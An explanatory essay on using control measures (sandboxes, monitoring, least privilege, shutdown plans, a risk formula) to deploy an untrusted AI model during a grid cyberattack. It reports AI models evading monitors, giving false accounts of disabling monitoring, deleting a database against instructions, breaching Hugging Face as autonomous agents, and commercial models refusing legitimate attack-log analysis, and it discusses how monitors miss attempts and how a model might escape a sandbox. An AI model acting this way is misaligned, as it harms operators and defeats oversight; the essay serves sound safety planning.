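# Using AI control measures to deploy an untrusted model in an emergency

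## What it means to deploy an untrusted model in an emergency

An emergency deployment means using an AI model in a crisis before anyone has finished the safety checks it would normally have to pass. Officials may want to do this because the most capable model is usually the newest, and so the one people know least about. During a spreading cyberattack or an epidemic, they may have an older model that they have good reason to trust and a stronger one that they do not.

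The models are general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and analyse data. Many now run as agents, which use tools, create files and act on the internet with little human supervision. This makes a bad choice more dangerous, because an agent with access to an organisation's servers can do damage directly, not just through people who act on its answers.

Developers normally require a new model to pass a check, called a release gate, before people may use it. A vetted model has passed its safety tests and has a record of use, and it is usually older and weaker than the best model available. An untrusted model is one whose developers and users lack good evidence that it will not act against their intentions. It may be entirely well behaved, but nobody can know that yet. Control measures are safeguards that should limit the harm even if the model is not well behaved, and a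 control protocol is a fixed arrangement of these measures. The main question about emergency deployment is whether control measures can substitute for the missing evidence for as long as the crisis lasts.

### A power grid under attack

Suppose an attack is spreading through the control networks of a power grid, the computers that open and close circuit breakers and balance supply against demand. It moves between control centres through flaws in their software, and engineers are using a vetted model to find and repair those flaws. The model does this competently but too slowly, and the attackers are reaching new parts of the grid faster than the engineers can close them off. A developer finished training a much stronger model last week, but its safety tests will take another three weeks.

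Emergency planners often work from hypothetical scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) takes this method from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. The paper uses scenarios to look for gaps in the US government's ability to handle AI threats. Such a scenario can reveal a gap in a plan, but it isn't evidence of how likely the event is.

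Still, the elements of this scenario are plausible. Curi (2026) first reported, in the Axios story *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that AI companies are rehearsing for a disaster. According to Digital Trends' summary of her story, *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, the rehearsals centre on a large cyberattack that disrupts financial services, internet connections, electricity or water, and several industry insiders expect a major incident within six to twelve months. Much of the planning concerns the political aftermath, such as how to brief Congress before it legislates in anger, so it is only loosely relevant to choosing which model to use during the emergency.

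It is even more common for a developer to have a stronger model that it hasn't released, since every new model spends some time between the end of training and release. But some developers' staff are unusually worried about the models now at that stage. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* relays a 2026 Axios article, based on more than two dozen sources, in which insiders described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations for human monitors. These accounts are second-hand and come from largely unnamed people, but if they are even roughly right, the model officials would most want in a crisis could be one that its developer has trouble controlling.

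### Untested, inconclusive and failed

The word "untrusted" covers models in quite different positions. A model may have had no safety tests, so officials know something about how its predecessors behaved and what its developer was trying to build, but little else. The grid model is close to this. It has failed no tests, but testers have not yet run most of them.

Tests can also be inconclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how this happened to several companies in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. This is a precedent for using safeguards to make up for an inconclusive test, but a limited one for deploying an untrusted model in an emergency.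 The companies were worried about what customers might do with the models, not about what the models might do unprompted, and they were not under time pressure from a crisis.

Deploying a model that has failed a safety test is worse than deploying an untested one, because officials are then acting against evidence rather than without it. How much worse depends on the test. If the grid model gave too much help to a tester posing as a weapon-maker, that matters little when its users are known engineers asking about circuit-breaker software. But if it switched off a monitoring tool in a simulation and then gave a false account of what it had done, as Bengio and colleagues report of some models in laboratory experiments, the failure is directly relevant to the job it is about to get.

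Passing tests does not prove that a model is safe either. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until the model is deployed. This is a good reason to ask for a record of use, and not only passed tests, before calling a model vetted. For the same reason, three more weeks of testing would give the grid's operators less certainty than they might expect.

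### Misuse, misalignment and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a model does harm by doing what someone asks of it, and the fault lies with that person. In misalignment, the model itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. According to Digital Trends, the companies' rehearsals include both, with some scenarios in which AI agents escape from a test environment and others in which malicious people exploit a publicly available model. Either problem could cause a power failure, but the remedies differ. A developer can reduce misuse by choosing its users carefully and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Neither step prevents a model from taking a harmful action that nobody requested.

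In the grid case, the users are engineers who want to keep the power on, so misalignment is a larger worry than misuse. Misuse is still a risk, because a list of the grid's unrepaired flaws would be as valuable to the attackers as to the defenders, and someone has to keep the attackers from getting it.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can become misaligned without anyone intending harm. First, developers may train it towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for clearing alarms on a simulated grid might learn to silence them. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in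 the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A model can also malfunction without pursuing any unintended aim. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such faults might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment completely. It also describes two small real failures. One AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and a shopping agent bought a product when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. The paper classes both as "deviations", events that cause limited harm and that people can stop with little effort or expense. Whether an unintended aim or an ordinary error caused the database deletion may interest researchers, but it makes little difference to the people restoring the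 data.

Much of the appeal of control measures is that they can be used without knowing whether the model is misaligned. Alignment means making a model pursue the aims that people intend, while control means limiting the harm if it does not. The two can be used together, but in an emergency deployment nobody has adequately checked the model's aims. Some control measures are also quick. Engineers can withhold an internet connection in an afternoon, whereas good evidence about a model's aims takes weeks to gather, if anyone can gather it at all. However, Bengio and colleagues call AI control a nascent field, and the convenience of its methods does not show that they are ready for an emergency such as a failing power grid.

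### What makes it an emergency

Here, an emergency is a situation in which serious harm is growing, waiting would let preventable harm occur, and the normal pre-release checks take longer than the time available. All three conditions must hold. A drought that lasts for years may do more harm than an attack on a power grid, but it leaves time for three weeks of testing. A burst dam may be a catastrophe, but once the water has drained away, deploying a stronger model three weeks earlier may prevent little further harm. The grid attack qualifies because the attackers control more of the network each day and the fight would be over before the tests were finished.

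People will disagree about whether some borderline cases are emergencies. In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a developer deploys a powerful new system internally without knowing whether its safeguards are sufficient, because it fears that a less cautious competitor will build something similar and overtake it. The developer might sincerely call that an emergency. But the growing harm is then a forecast about a rival, which nobody outside the company can check in the way that engineers can watch control centres drop off a network. If a forecast like this were enough, a developer could declare an emergency at almost any time.

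There is also no settled threshold for how serious the harm must be. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper on Chinese policy, reserves the word "catastrophe" for loss of life, injury or loss of property on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. It also notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In the United States, Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill with numerical thresholds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths...*, the government could block a model's release only if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Both standards apply to harm that AI might cause, so they don't establish how bad some other disaster must get before officials may bypass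 the usual checks and use an AI model to fight it.

A second threshold, which is easier to overlook, is the point at which the deployed untrusted model's own behaviour becomes an emergency. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND of what governments and developers could do if human oversight failed to constrain an autonomous AI system. Among other things, the study examined the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage the risks of stronger models. The frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and set no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

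For example, an engineer might notice that the new model, while helping to repair the grid, is trying to contact a computer unrelated to the task. This could be a harmless bug or the first sign of something much worse. If nobody has agreed beforehand what should lead to a shutdown, the engineers must decide on the spot, while the attack is still spreading and they have a strong incentive to keep the model running.

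Somani and colleagues also found that governments and developers lacked a common view of which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They considered firewalls, malware detection and other standard security tools essential but possibly insufficient, and thought containment might fail altogether if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers write well-defined escalation protocols, train staff on them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

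Companies have revised their frameworks since the RAND study came out in July 2025, so its finding may not hold for every current framework. The gap was already known by then. A year earlier, Wasil and colleagues had called for "triggers" that would specify when the US government should activate its emergency plans, and for regular drills to test those plans. In 2026, Gruetzemacher still found in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature was almost exclusively about alignment and prevention, with little on what to do after control is lost.

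### The main control measures

An affordance is something a model can do in its setting, such as run code, send messages or reach the internet. A permission is something it is authorised to do, and a model may be authorised to do less than it can. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system can open a social media site and read the posts but is not permitted to publish any. Restricting affordances means removing every ability that the task does not require. The grid model needs to read control software but does not need an email account.

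A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from outside systems, so that errors or attacks stay inside it. Engineers could give the new model a copy of the grid's software in a sandbox and let it look for flaws there.

Trusted monitoring means having a vetted model or a person check what the untrusted model does. The check can come before an action takes effect, so that a suspicious repair never reaches the grid, or right after, so that someone can reverse the action. The vetted model that was too slow at finding flaws might still be good enough to check the stronger model's repairs.

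An audit is a review of a model's actions after the fact, using records of what it did. It cannot stop the first harmful act, but it can uncover damage that monitoring missed, such as a repair that removes one flaw but introduces another. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard.

### The choices

The people responsible for the grid have four basic options:

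1. Wait three weeks for the tests, and fight the attack by other means until then.
2. Carry on with the vetted model, and accept that it is losing ground.
3. Use the new model under restrictions, with some combination of the measures above.
4. Use the new model freely, with direct access to the live network and authority to install its own repairs.

They can combine some of these options. The vetted model can keep working while the tests run, and an early result might change the decision.

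The third option also covers many kinds of deployment. Stix and colleagues judge a deployment by both its environment and its use. For example, a military system that transcribes archive documents carries a different risk from one that helps to select targets. A power grid is a high-stakes environment by their standards, since failures there do severe harm and can cascade before anyone has time to respond. But even there, a model that studies copied software in a sealed laboratory does a much less dangerous job than one that sends commands to circuit breakers. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards.

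They also concede that restrictions make a system less useful, which could quickly become a problem in the grid case. If the new model has no access to the live network, engineers have to check each repair and install it themselves at hundreds of sites, while the software carrying out the attack works much faster than they can.

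## When the benefit could outweigh the risk

Using an untrusted model in an emergency makes sense only if four things are true:

1. The emergency is real, and officials have diagnosed it correctly.
2. The untrusted model can do something that the best vetted alternative cannot.
3. The safeguards leave enough of that extra benefit to be worth having.
4. The remaining risk is smaller than the remaining benefit.

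In the grid attack, engineers can watch control centres drop off the network and measure how long the vetted model takes to make repairs. They have no comparable way to see whether the new model would act against them, so most of the difficulty is in comparing the risk with the benefit. The other premises can also fail, and checking them first takes less effort.

### Diagnosing the emergency

Officials can correctly recognize that something terrible is happening but misidentify its cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that put players in this position. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who played senior US officials advising the president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. The rest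 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories, and nobody knew their motives.

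The players' plans depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week.

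In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. Smith and colleagues do not say whether that AI would have passed its safety tests. The exercise is decent evidence that officials would ask for such tools in a crisis, but it doesn't show that the tools would work, because the game did not simulate their use.

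Attribution was also hard in a real attack in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know which model powered the agents. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main attack took place between July 11 and 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20.

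Defenders can often fix a vulnerability without knowing who is attacking. Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used and replaced the affected credentials without knowing whose agents they were. The RAND players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. If the untrusted model's job is this narrow, an incomplete diagnosis may be good enough. But attribution still matters for choosing the model, because officials who don't know which AI is attacking them could end up deploying a closely related one.

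### What the stronger model adds

A newer model can sometimes do a job that its predecessor cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test, which the institute had spent five months preparing, in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

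If repairing the grid were like this, giving the older model more time would not help. But Zero Energy tested the models' ability to attack. Defenders also benefit from finding flaws, but they must then repair them without breaking the software that keeps the power on. The simulated network also had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test shows that a large gap between model generations is possible, but officials would still need to check whether one exists for the repairs they need.

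Hugging Face, by contrast, did not need a leading commercial model to work out what its attackers had done. Its staff tried such models first, but then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. With it they analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. An official who insisted during those hours that only the most powerful unreleased model could help would have been wrong.

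The best alternative to an untrusted model might be to take the system under attack offline. After detecting a suspected AI-assisted attack on its networks in late 2026, the Canadian government said it might take some public websites and services offline while it installed security patches (BetaKit, *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*). In a related breach, officials discovered an intrusion into the online system for military export permits on November 25 and restored service on November 28. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. Even so, a country can manage without an export portal for three days much more easily than without electricity. The benefit of using an untrusted model therefore depends a great deal on whether people can do without the system it would defend.

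So officials should ask what the vetted model could achieve with more computing power, more copies running at once and more engineers working with it. These resources may close much of the gap if the model is only slow, but probably won't if it fails at the task however long it runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Zero Energy.

### What the safeguards take away

Safeguards can remove the whole benefit of a model. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 because the commercial models refused to help analyse the attack. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails against dangerous requests could not distinguish the victims from attackers. These guardrails were there to prevent misuse, not to control a misaligned model, but control measures could also block legitimate work. If the grid's monitoring system blocks every command that resembles an attack on a circuit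 breaker, it will also block many of the commands needed for repairs.

Other safeguards have much smaller drawbacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two EU cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, used several AI models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws the models found and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. In another case, Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a router manufacturer's software. Polish researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems before the manufacturer released fixes.

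OpenAI sells these models and chose the examples, so they are likely to be favourable ones. They also come from planned work, in which a maintainer could take an extra day over a report. They still show that a model's work can be useful when humans have to check it, if each result is easy to verify and few are false alarms. A list of suspected flaws in the grid's software meets those conditions, but a stream of commands to circuit breakers does not, because an engineer would have to understand the state of the whole network to judge each command and might have only seconds to do it.

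### The decision rule

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Officials should deploy the untrusted model if

**B − c > p × m × D**

where

- B is the loss that the model would avoid beyond what the best vetted alternative would avoid,
- c is the part of that benefit lost to the safeguards,
- p is the chance that the model makes a harmful attempt,
- m is the chance that the safeguards miss the attempt, and
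- D is the damage it then does.

The left side is the benefit that survives the safeguards, and the right side is the expected damage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new model would save the grid $1 billion more than the vetted model would. Engineers check every repair before installing it, and the delay costs $200 million, which leaves a benefit of $800 million. They estimate an 8% chance that the model attempts something harmful and a 25% chance that they miss the attempt, which would then do $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.08 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $400 million. This is less than the remaining benefit, so they should deploy the model.

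Suppose the model could reach more of the grid, so that a successful attempt would do 100,000 of damage. If nothing else changes, the expected damage rises to 2,000, which is more than the benefit of 800, so they should not deploy. They would break even if a successful attempt did 40,000 of damage.

The table also includes two other arrangements. Without safeguards, delay causes no losses, but every harmful attempt succeeds. Under strict safeguards, engineers miss only 5% of harmful attempts, but the delay from extra checking causes a loss of 700.

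| Safeguards | Damage if an attempt succeeds | Remaining benefit | Expected damage | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | No |
| Moderate | 20,000 | 800 | 400 | Yes |
| Strict | 20,000 | 300 | 80 | Yes |
| None | 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Moderate | 100,000 | 800 | 2,000 | No |
| Strict | 100,000 | 300 | 400 | No |

When the possible damage is 20,000, deploying the model is worth the risk only with safeguards. Strict safeguards are safer than moderate ones, but they reduce the net gain from 400 to 220. When the possible damage is 100,000, the risk outweighs the benefit even with strict safeguards.

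Among other simplifications, the rule treats the vetted alternative as harmless, which no model is. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public, although OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards at the time. Strictly, the right side should include only the extra risk that the untrusted model adds.

It also assumes that a harmful model gets only one try. If engineers catch an attempt and shut the model down, the 25% figure still holds. If they ignore the warning and keep using the model, it can try again. After five independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The expected damage in the first example then rises from 400 to about 1,220, and the deployment becomes a mistake. Agreeing on shutdown conditions in advance is therefore even more important.

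### Why p and m are the hardest numbers

Engineers can estimate B from how fast the attack is spreading and how quickly each model finds flaws. They can estimate c by trying out the safeguards for an hour. They can at least start to estimate D from a list of the systems the model could reach. But they can't estimate the chance of a harmful attempt from any of this, and they are about to skip the tests that would help.

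A quick batch of trials doesn't help much either. If a model behaves well in 36 independent trials, standard statistics gives about 95% confidence that it would misbehave in fewer than 8% of such trials. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial would also have to resemble an entire deployment, which might involve thousands of tasks, because p is the chance of a harmful attempt over the whole deployment. Even then, the model might recognise the trials as tests.

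The chance of a harmful attempt also depends on how people set the model up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. This result deserves some caution because OpenAI was measuring its own product after an embarrassing incident. But if the effect is close to that size, a rate of 8% in one setting could be less than 0.1% in another, and an emergency team that improvises a new setting has little idea where in that range the rate will fall.

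OpenAI attributed the models' behaviour to a combination it called rare: impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that led models away from their goal. The combination might be less rare in an emergency, when engineers could easily tell several copies of a model to keep working until the grid is safe and give them repairs they cannot finish within their permissions.

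Estimating m is also difficult because people can't count the harmful attempts they miss. If the grid's monitoring team catches ten attempts, there may have been ten or forty. The team can estimate its miss rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many it finds, but that takes time, and the planted actions may be easier to spot than the model's own. The true miss rate would be much higher if the model acted only when it expected to escape notice. The two probabilities are therefore not independent, and a more capable model may raise both m and D.

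Outside evaluators face a similar problem even without a crisis. According to The Jakarta Post, the AI Security Institute said that the models' capabilities probably exceeded what it had reported in its Zero Energy results. The models had also found ways into the network that its designers had not intentionally put there. If specialists with five months to prepare can be surprised, the grid's engineers should not rely heavily on a list of possible damage that they drew up in an afternoon.

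I think the rule is still useful even though two of its inputs are guesses, because officials can work out how high the risk must be to cancel the benefit. With a remaining benefit of 800 and possible damage of 20,000, the deployment breaks even when p × m is 0.04, or one chance in 25. Officials can then debate whether the chance of an undetected harmful attempt is above or below one in 25, which is easier than agreeing on two separate numbers. They can also see how little room for error they have. If the chance of an attempt is 12% rather than 8%, and the chance of missing it is 40% rather than 25%, both plausible errors in a rushed estimate, the expected damage is 960, which exceeds the benefit and makes the deployment a mistake.

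### Damage that nobody can undo

The expected loss of 400 in the first example is an average over a 98% chance of no disaster and a 2% chance of a loss of 20,000. A government that could recover from such a loss, and that faced many similar and unrelated decisions, would do better overall by following the rule. But if the loss is permanent, there may be no later decisions to make up for it.

Very large values of D also require more precise estimates of p and m than anyone can make. If the worst outcome would do 10 million units of harm on the example's scale, a remaining benefit of 800 justifies deployment only if the chance of an undetected harmful attempt is below one in 12,500. No rushed test could distinguish that from one in 1,000, so the answer depends almost entirely on how optimistic the person doing the calculation is.

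Doing nothing can also cause irreversible damage. A long blackout kills people, and those deaths belong in B. But engineers can see roughly how fast the blackout is spreading and what will happen next, whereas a model that escapes their control may do damage with no obvious upper limit.

Engineers should limit D before applying the rule. They can keep the model away from live controls, preserve clean copies of the grid's software and make sure that people can operate the circuit breakers by hand. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would help whether the damage came from the attackers or from a model brought in to stop them. If nobody can set a credible upper limit on the damage, the rule can't justify deploying the model.

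A short delay for testing can also be worthwhile. Say two days of testing would reduce the remaining benefit from 800 to 700, but would expose half of the models that would go on to make a harmful attempt. There is then a 4% chance that the test rules the model out and a 4% chance that a harmful model passes. The expected net gain is 0.96 × 700 − 0.04 × 0.25 × 20,000, or 472, compared with 400 from deploying immediately. If two days of testing would instead halve the remaining benefit, deploying immediately would be better.

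### When an AI caused the emergency

The rule is hardest to uphold when the attacker is itself an AI and the proposed defence is a stronger model or one related to the attacker. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper from November 2025, considers an extreme version of this, in which a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

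One way to stop the AI is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics it runs on. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Another way is to shut down the internet, which would cripple essential services and might not stop an AI that can find other routes. The third is to release specialised AI against it.

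Vermeer describes two kinds of software that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Both would need advanced hacking abilities, and the vermin would also have to modify themselves to spread into new environments.

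He introduces these as narrow tools with little or no independence, but recognises that they may not stay that way. A hunter/killer AI must be able to beat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control or aligned with human aims. Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible, since a constrained system could lose to an unconstrained one. In terms of the rule, c could be as large as B. He also treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. Omitting it may be sensible if the alternative is extinction, but doing so gives up one of the few ways of limiting D.

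The rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines, while the AI hunting it could have whole data centres to itself. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the constraints on the hunting AI, if a system's capability depends on the computing power available to it. But a trusted model with the same advantage might also beat a more capable rogue AI, in which case nobody would need the untrusted model. The case for deploying the untrusted model therefore depends partly on how far computing power can substitute for a better model, and the Zero Energy results are a reason not to assume that it always can.

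Vermeer concludes that specialised AI, though highly speculative, is more likely to work than the other two options, nuclear detonations and a global internet shutdown. This is a weak endorsement, given those alternatives. More broadly, he concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

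He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. For a smaller incident, those should usually come first. On July 20, OpenAI stopped the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models, although it found and stopped one more version on July 29. It could do this because the agents were running on its own computers. It has since used its own models to search for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure, which is much less risky than fighting agents that are still active.

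Gruetzemacher similarly recommends that responders first contain a rogue system, then eliminate it before relaxing the containment. But he also lists "countermeasure AI deployment" among the mildest responses to an AI that is deliberately undermining human control, next to closer monitoring and targeted isolation. If the countermeasure AI is itself untrusted, deploying it seems to belong among the more drastic responses. In a mild incident, people can usually switch machines off, so another AI would add little help, and releasing one could make the incident much worse.

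A model related to the attacker would be an even worse choice. If the victims of the Hugging Face attack had asked OpenAI that week for its most capable model, released or not, OpenAI might have offered the model that had led the attack, because it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Even a different model might join the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol that shared a message board with agents running on the main attacking model and used access that other agents had obtained. On July 19, agents running on yet another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. None of this required a prior agreement between the models. A model sent to clean up after another could find the same material.

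Under the rule, a single fact about the attacker's origin can reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker's behaviour came from training it shares with the proposed defender. If it did, the chance that the defender makes a harmful attempt is 60%, and if not, it is 8%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 34%. With the other numbers from the first example, the expected damage is 1,700, which exceeds the benefit of 800. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

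A model related to the attacker may well be the best guide to how the attacker works, and engineers could use it for that without giving it access to live systems. They could give it copied records, ask what the attacker was likely to do next, and check its answers against other evidence. They would still have to allow that it might mislead them or be influenced by instructions in the attacker's records.

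Hugging Face took a safer approach, using another developer's model on its own computers to read logs. This was partly luck, since it didn't know which model was behind the attack and couldn't rule out an open-weight one. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. For the grid's operators, that would mean testing such a model on copies of their control software before an emergency, so that an untrusted model would have less to add during an attack.

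## Limiting what the model can reach and do

The grid's operators have no quick way to learn whether the new model would act against them, but they can decide which computers it can access. Limiting its access mainly lowers D in the decision rule, the damage that a harmful attempt could do, and the operators can start without first estimating how likely an attempt is. Security engineers have always had to plan for dishonest employees and stolen passwords, and most of their precautions also apply to an AI model.

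### Abilities and permissions

The difference between affordances and permissions matters most when the model can do something that nobody has authorised. Suppose engineers tell the new model not to contact outside computers but leave its sandbox connected to the internet. They have withdrawn the permission but left the affordance, so the restriction works only if the model obeys it, and nobody has tested whether it will. If they disconnect the sandbox, the model's obedience matters much less.

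A software lock is more secure than an instruction but less secure than having no physical connection. A read-only account will stop a model from changing files even if the model ignores instructions, as long as it can't find a flaw in the software that enforces the lock. So when someone on the team says that the model can't reach the circuit breakers, the others should ask whether it has been told not to, is blocked by software, or has no physical connection to them.

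Stix and colleagues suggest checking whether the task needs each affordance. For each one it needs, they suggest listing all the actions it would make possible, including harmful ones, and working out which of those actions can be blocked with permissions. A web browser would let the grid model read equipment manuals, but it would also let the model send data out. Engineers could download the manuals themselves and leave out the browser.

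They also warn that a very advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. In the grid case, an engineer on the second night of a blackout might give the model more access without being manipulated, because it truthfully reported that it would work faster on the live network. Requests for more access should therefore go to someone who isn't working with the model.

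### Ordinary security practice

Under the principle of least privilege, engineers give each person or program only the access that its job requires. A copy of the model that looks for flaws in one manufacturer's breaker software gets that software and nothing else. Starting with narrow access is better than starting with broad access and narrowing it later, because people will ask for access they need but rarely ask to have access removed. Starting narrow slows the work somewhat in the first few hours of a crisis, when nobody knows yet exactly what the job requires.

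Each copy of the model should have its own credentials (the passwords or digital keys that let it into a system), which should expire within hours. Engineers can then cut off one copy without stopping the rest, and they can tell from the records which copy did what. They lose both advantages if the copies share a key, or if someone sets the model up with an engineer's account because that is quicker.

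Read-only access and working on copies protect the original from changes, but they don't keep its contents secret. A copy of the grid's control software has the same flaws as the original, and a copied log may contain working passwords. Someone has to remove the passwords before the model gets the log and treat the sandbox itself as a secret.

Cutting off the outside network is complicated because the model usually runs outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its sandboxes are isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. The model runs on other machines, which for the grid's operators would probably be in the developer's data centre. Grid data would go to the data centre over a network link, and commands would come back. Engineers can allow only this traffic. They could instead run the model on government hardware,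 which would remove the link but create another copy of a powerful untested model that someone could steal. With the attack already spreading, restricting the link is the more realistic choice.

Human execution means that the model writes out a proposed change and a person carries it out. The person can refuse, and the model can't make many changes before anyone notices the first. The live network also never has to accept commands from the model.

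Finally, the operators need a tested way to shut the model down. They should be able to stop every copy, cancel its credentials and close the link, using systems that the model can't alter, while the grid keeps running without it. Stopping every copy can be difficult. OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack on July 19 and blocked them all the next day, but it did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25, and it found a related version still running on July 29. It has since started building tools to halt tests across the whole company by type of task or agent. A grid operator with a few copies in one sandbox has a much easier job, but only if nobody has started an extra copy somewhere else to save time.

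### Four levels of access to the grid

How much of this the operators need depends on what they want the model to do. Stix and colleagues grade a loss of control by its severity and by how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. The second measure is especially useful here because two levels of access with similar benefits can differ greatly in how much people can undo.

At the lowest level, the model only analyses copied logs. It could work out how the attackers got in and which control centres they are likely to try next. It could also miss a compromised control centre or deliberately conceal one. Engineers can delete the sandbox and start again with another model, but they can't recall leaked information or reverse the effects of a bad decision based on the model's advice, such as cutting power to a region the attackers hadn't reached.

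Next, the model could propose patches, which are repairs to the software. It would need a copy of the control software but still no connection to the live grid. In the grid example, most of the benefit comes from this step, because the vetted model is too slow at finding and repairing flaws. However, the model would also learn the grid's weak points, and any patch might contain a new flaw, whether deliberate or accidental. A patch has no effect until someone installs it. After that, engineers can return to the old version if they kept it, but that version has the flaw the attackers are using. Installing each patch at a few sites first would be sensible.

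At the third level, the model tests its patches on a replica of the control network. If a patch stops a breaker from closing, the model can discover this and correct the patch without taking up an engineer's time, so fewer bad patches reach the people who check them. But to run these tests, the model must be able to run code and change settings, and it could use the same abilities to look for a way out. Engineers can wipe the replica and rebuild it from clean copies kept elsewhere, although this won't help if the model has already got out. The most likely way out is something the replica shares with the live grid, such as a password or a server that distributes updates.

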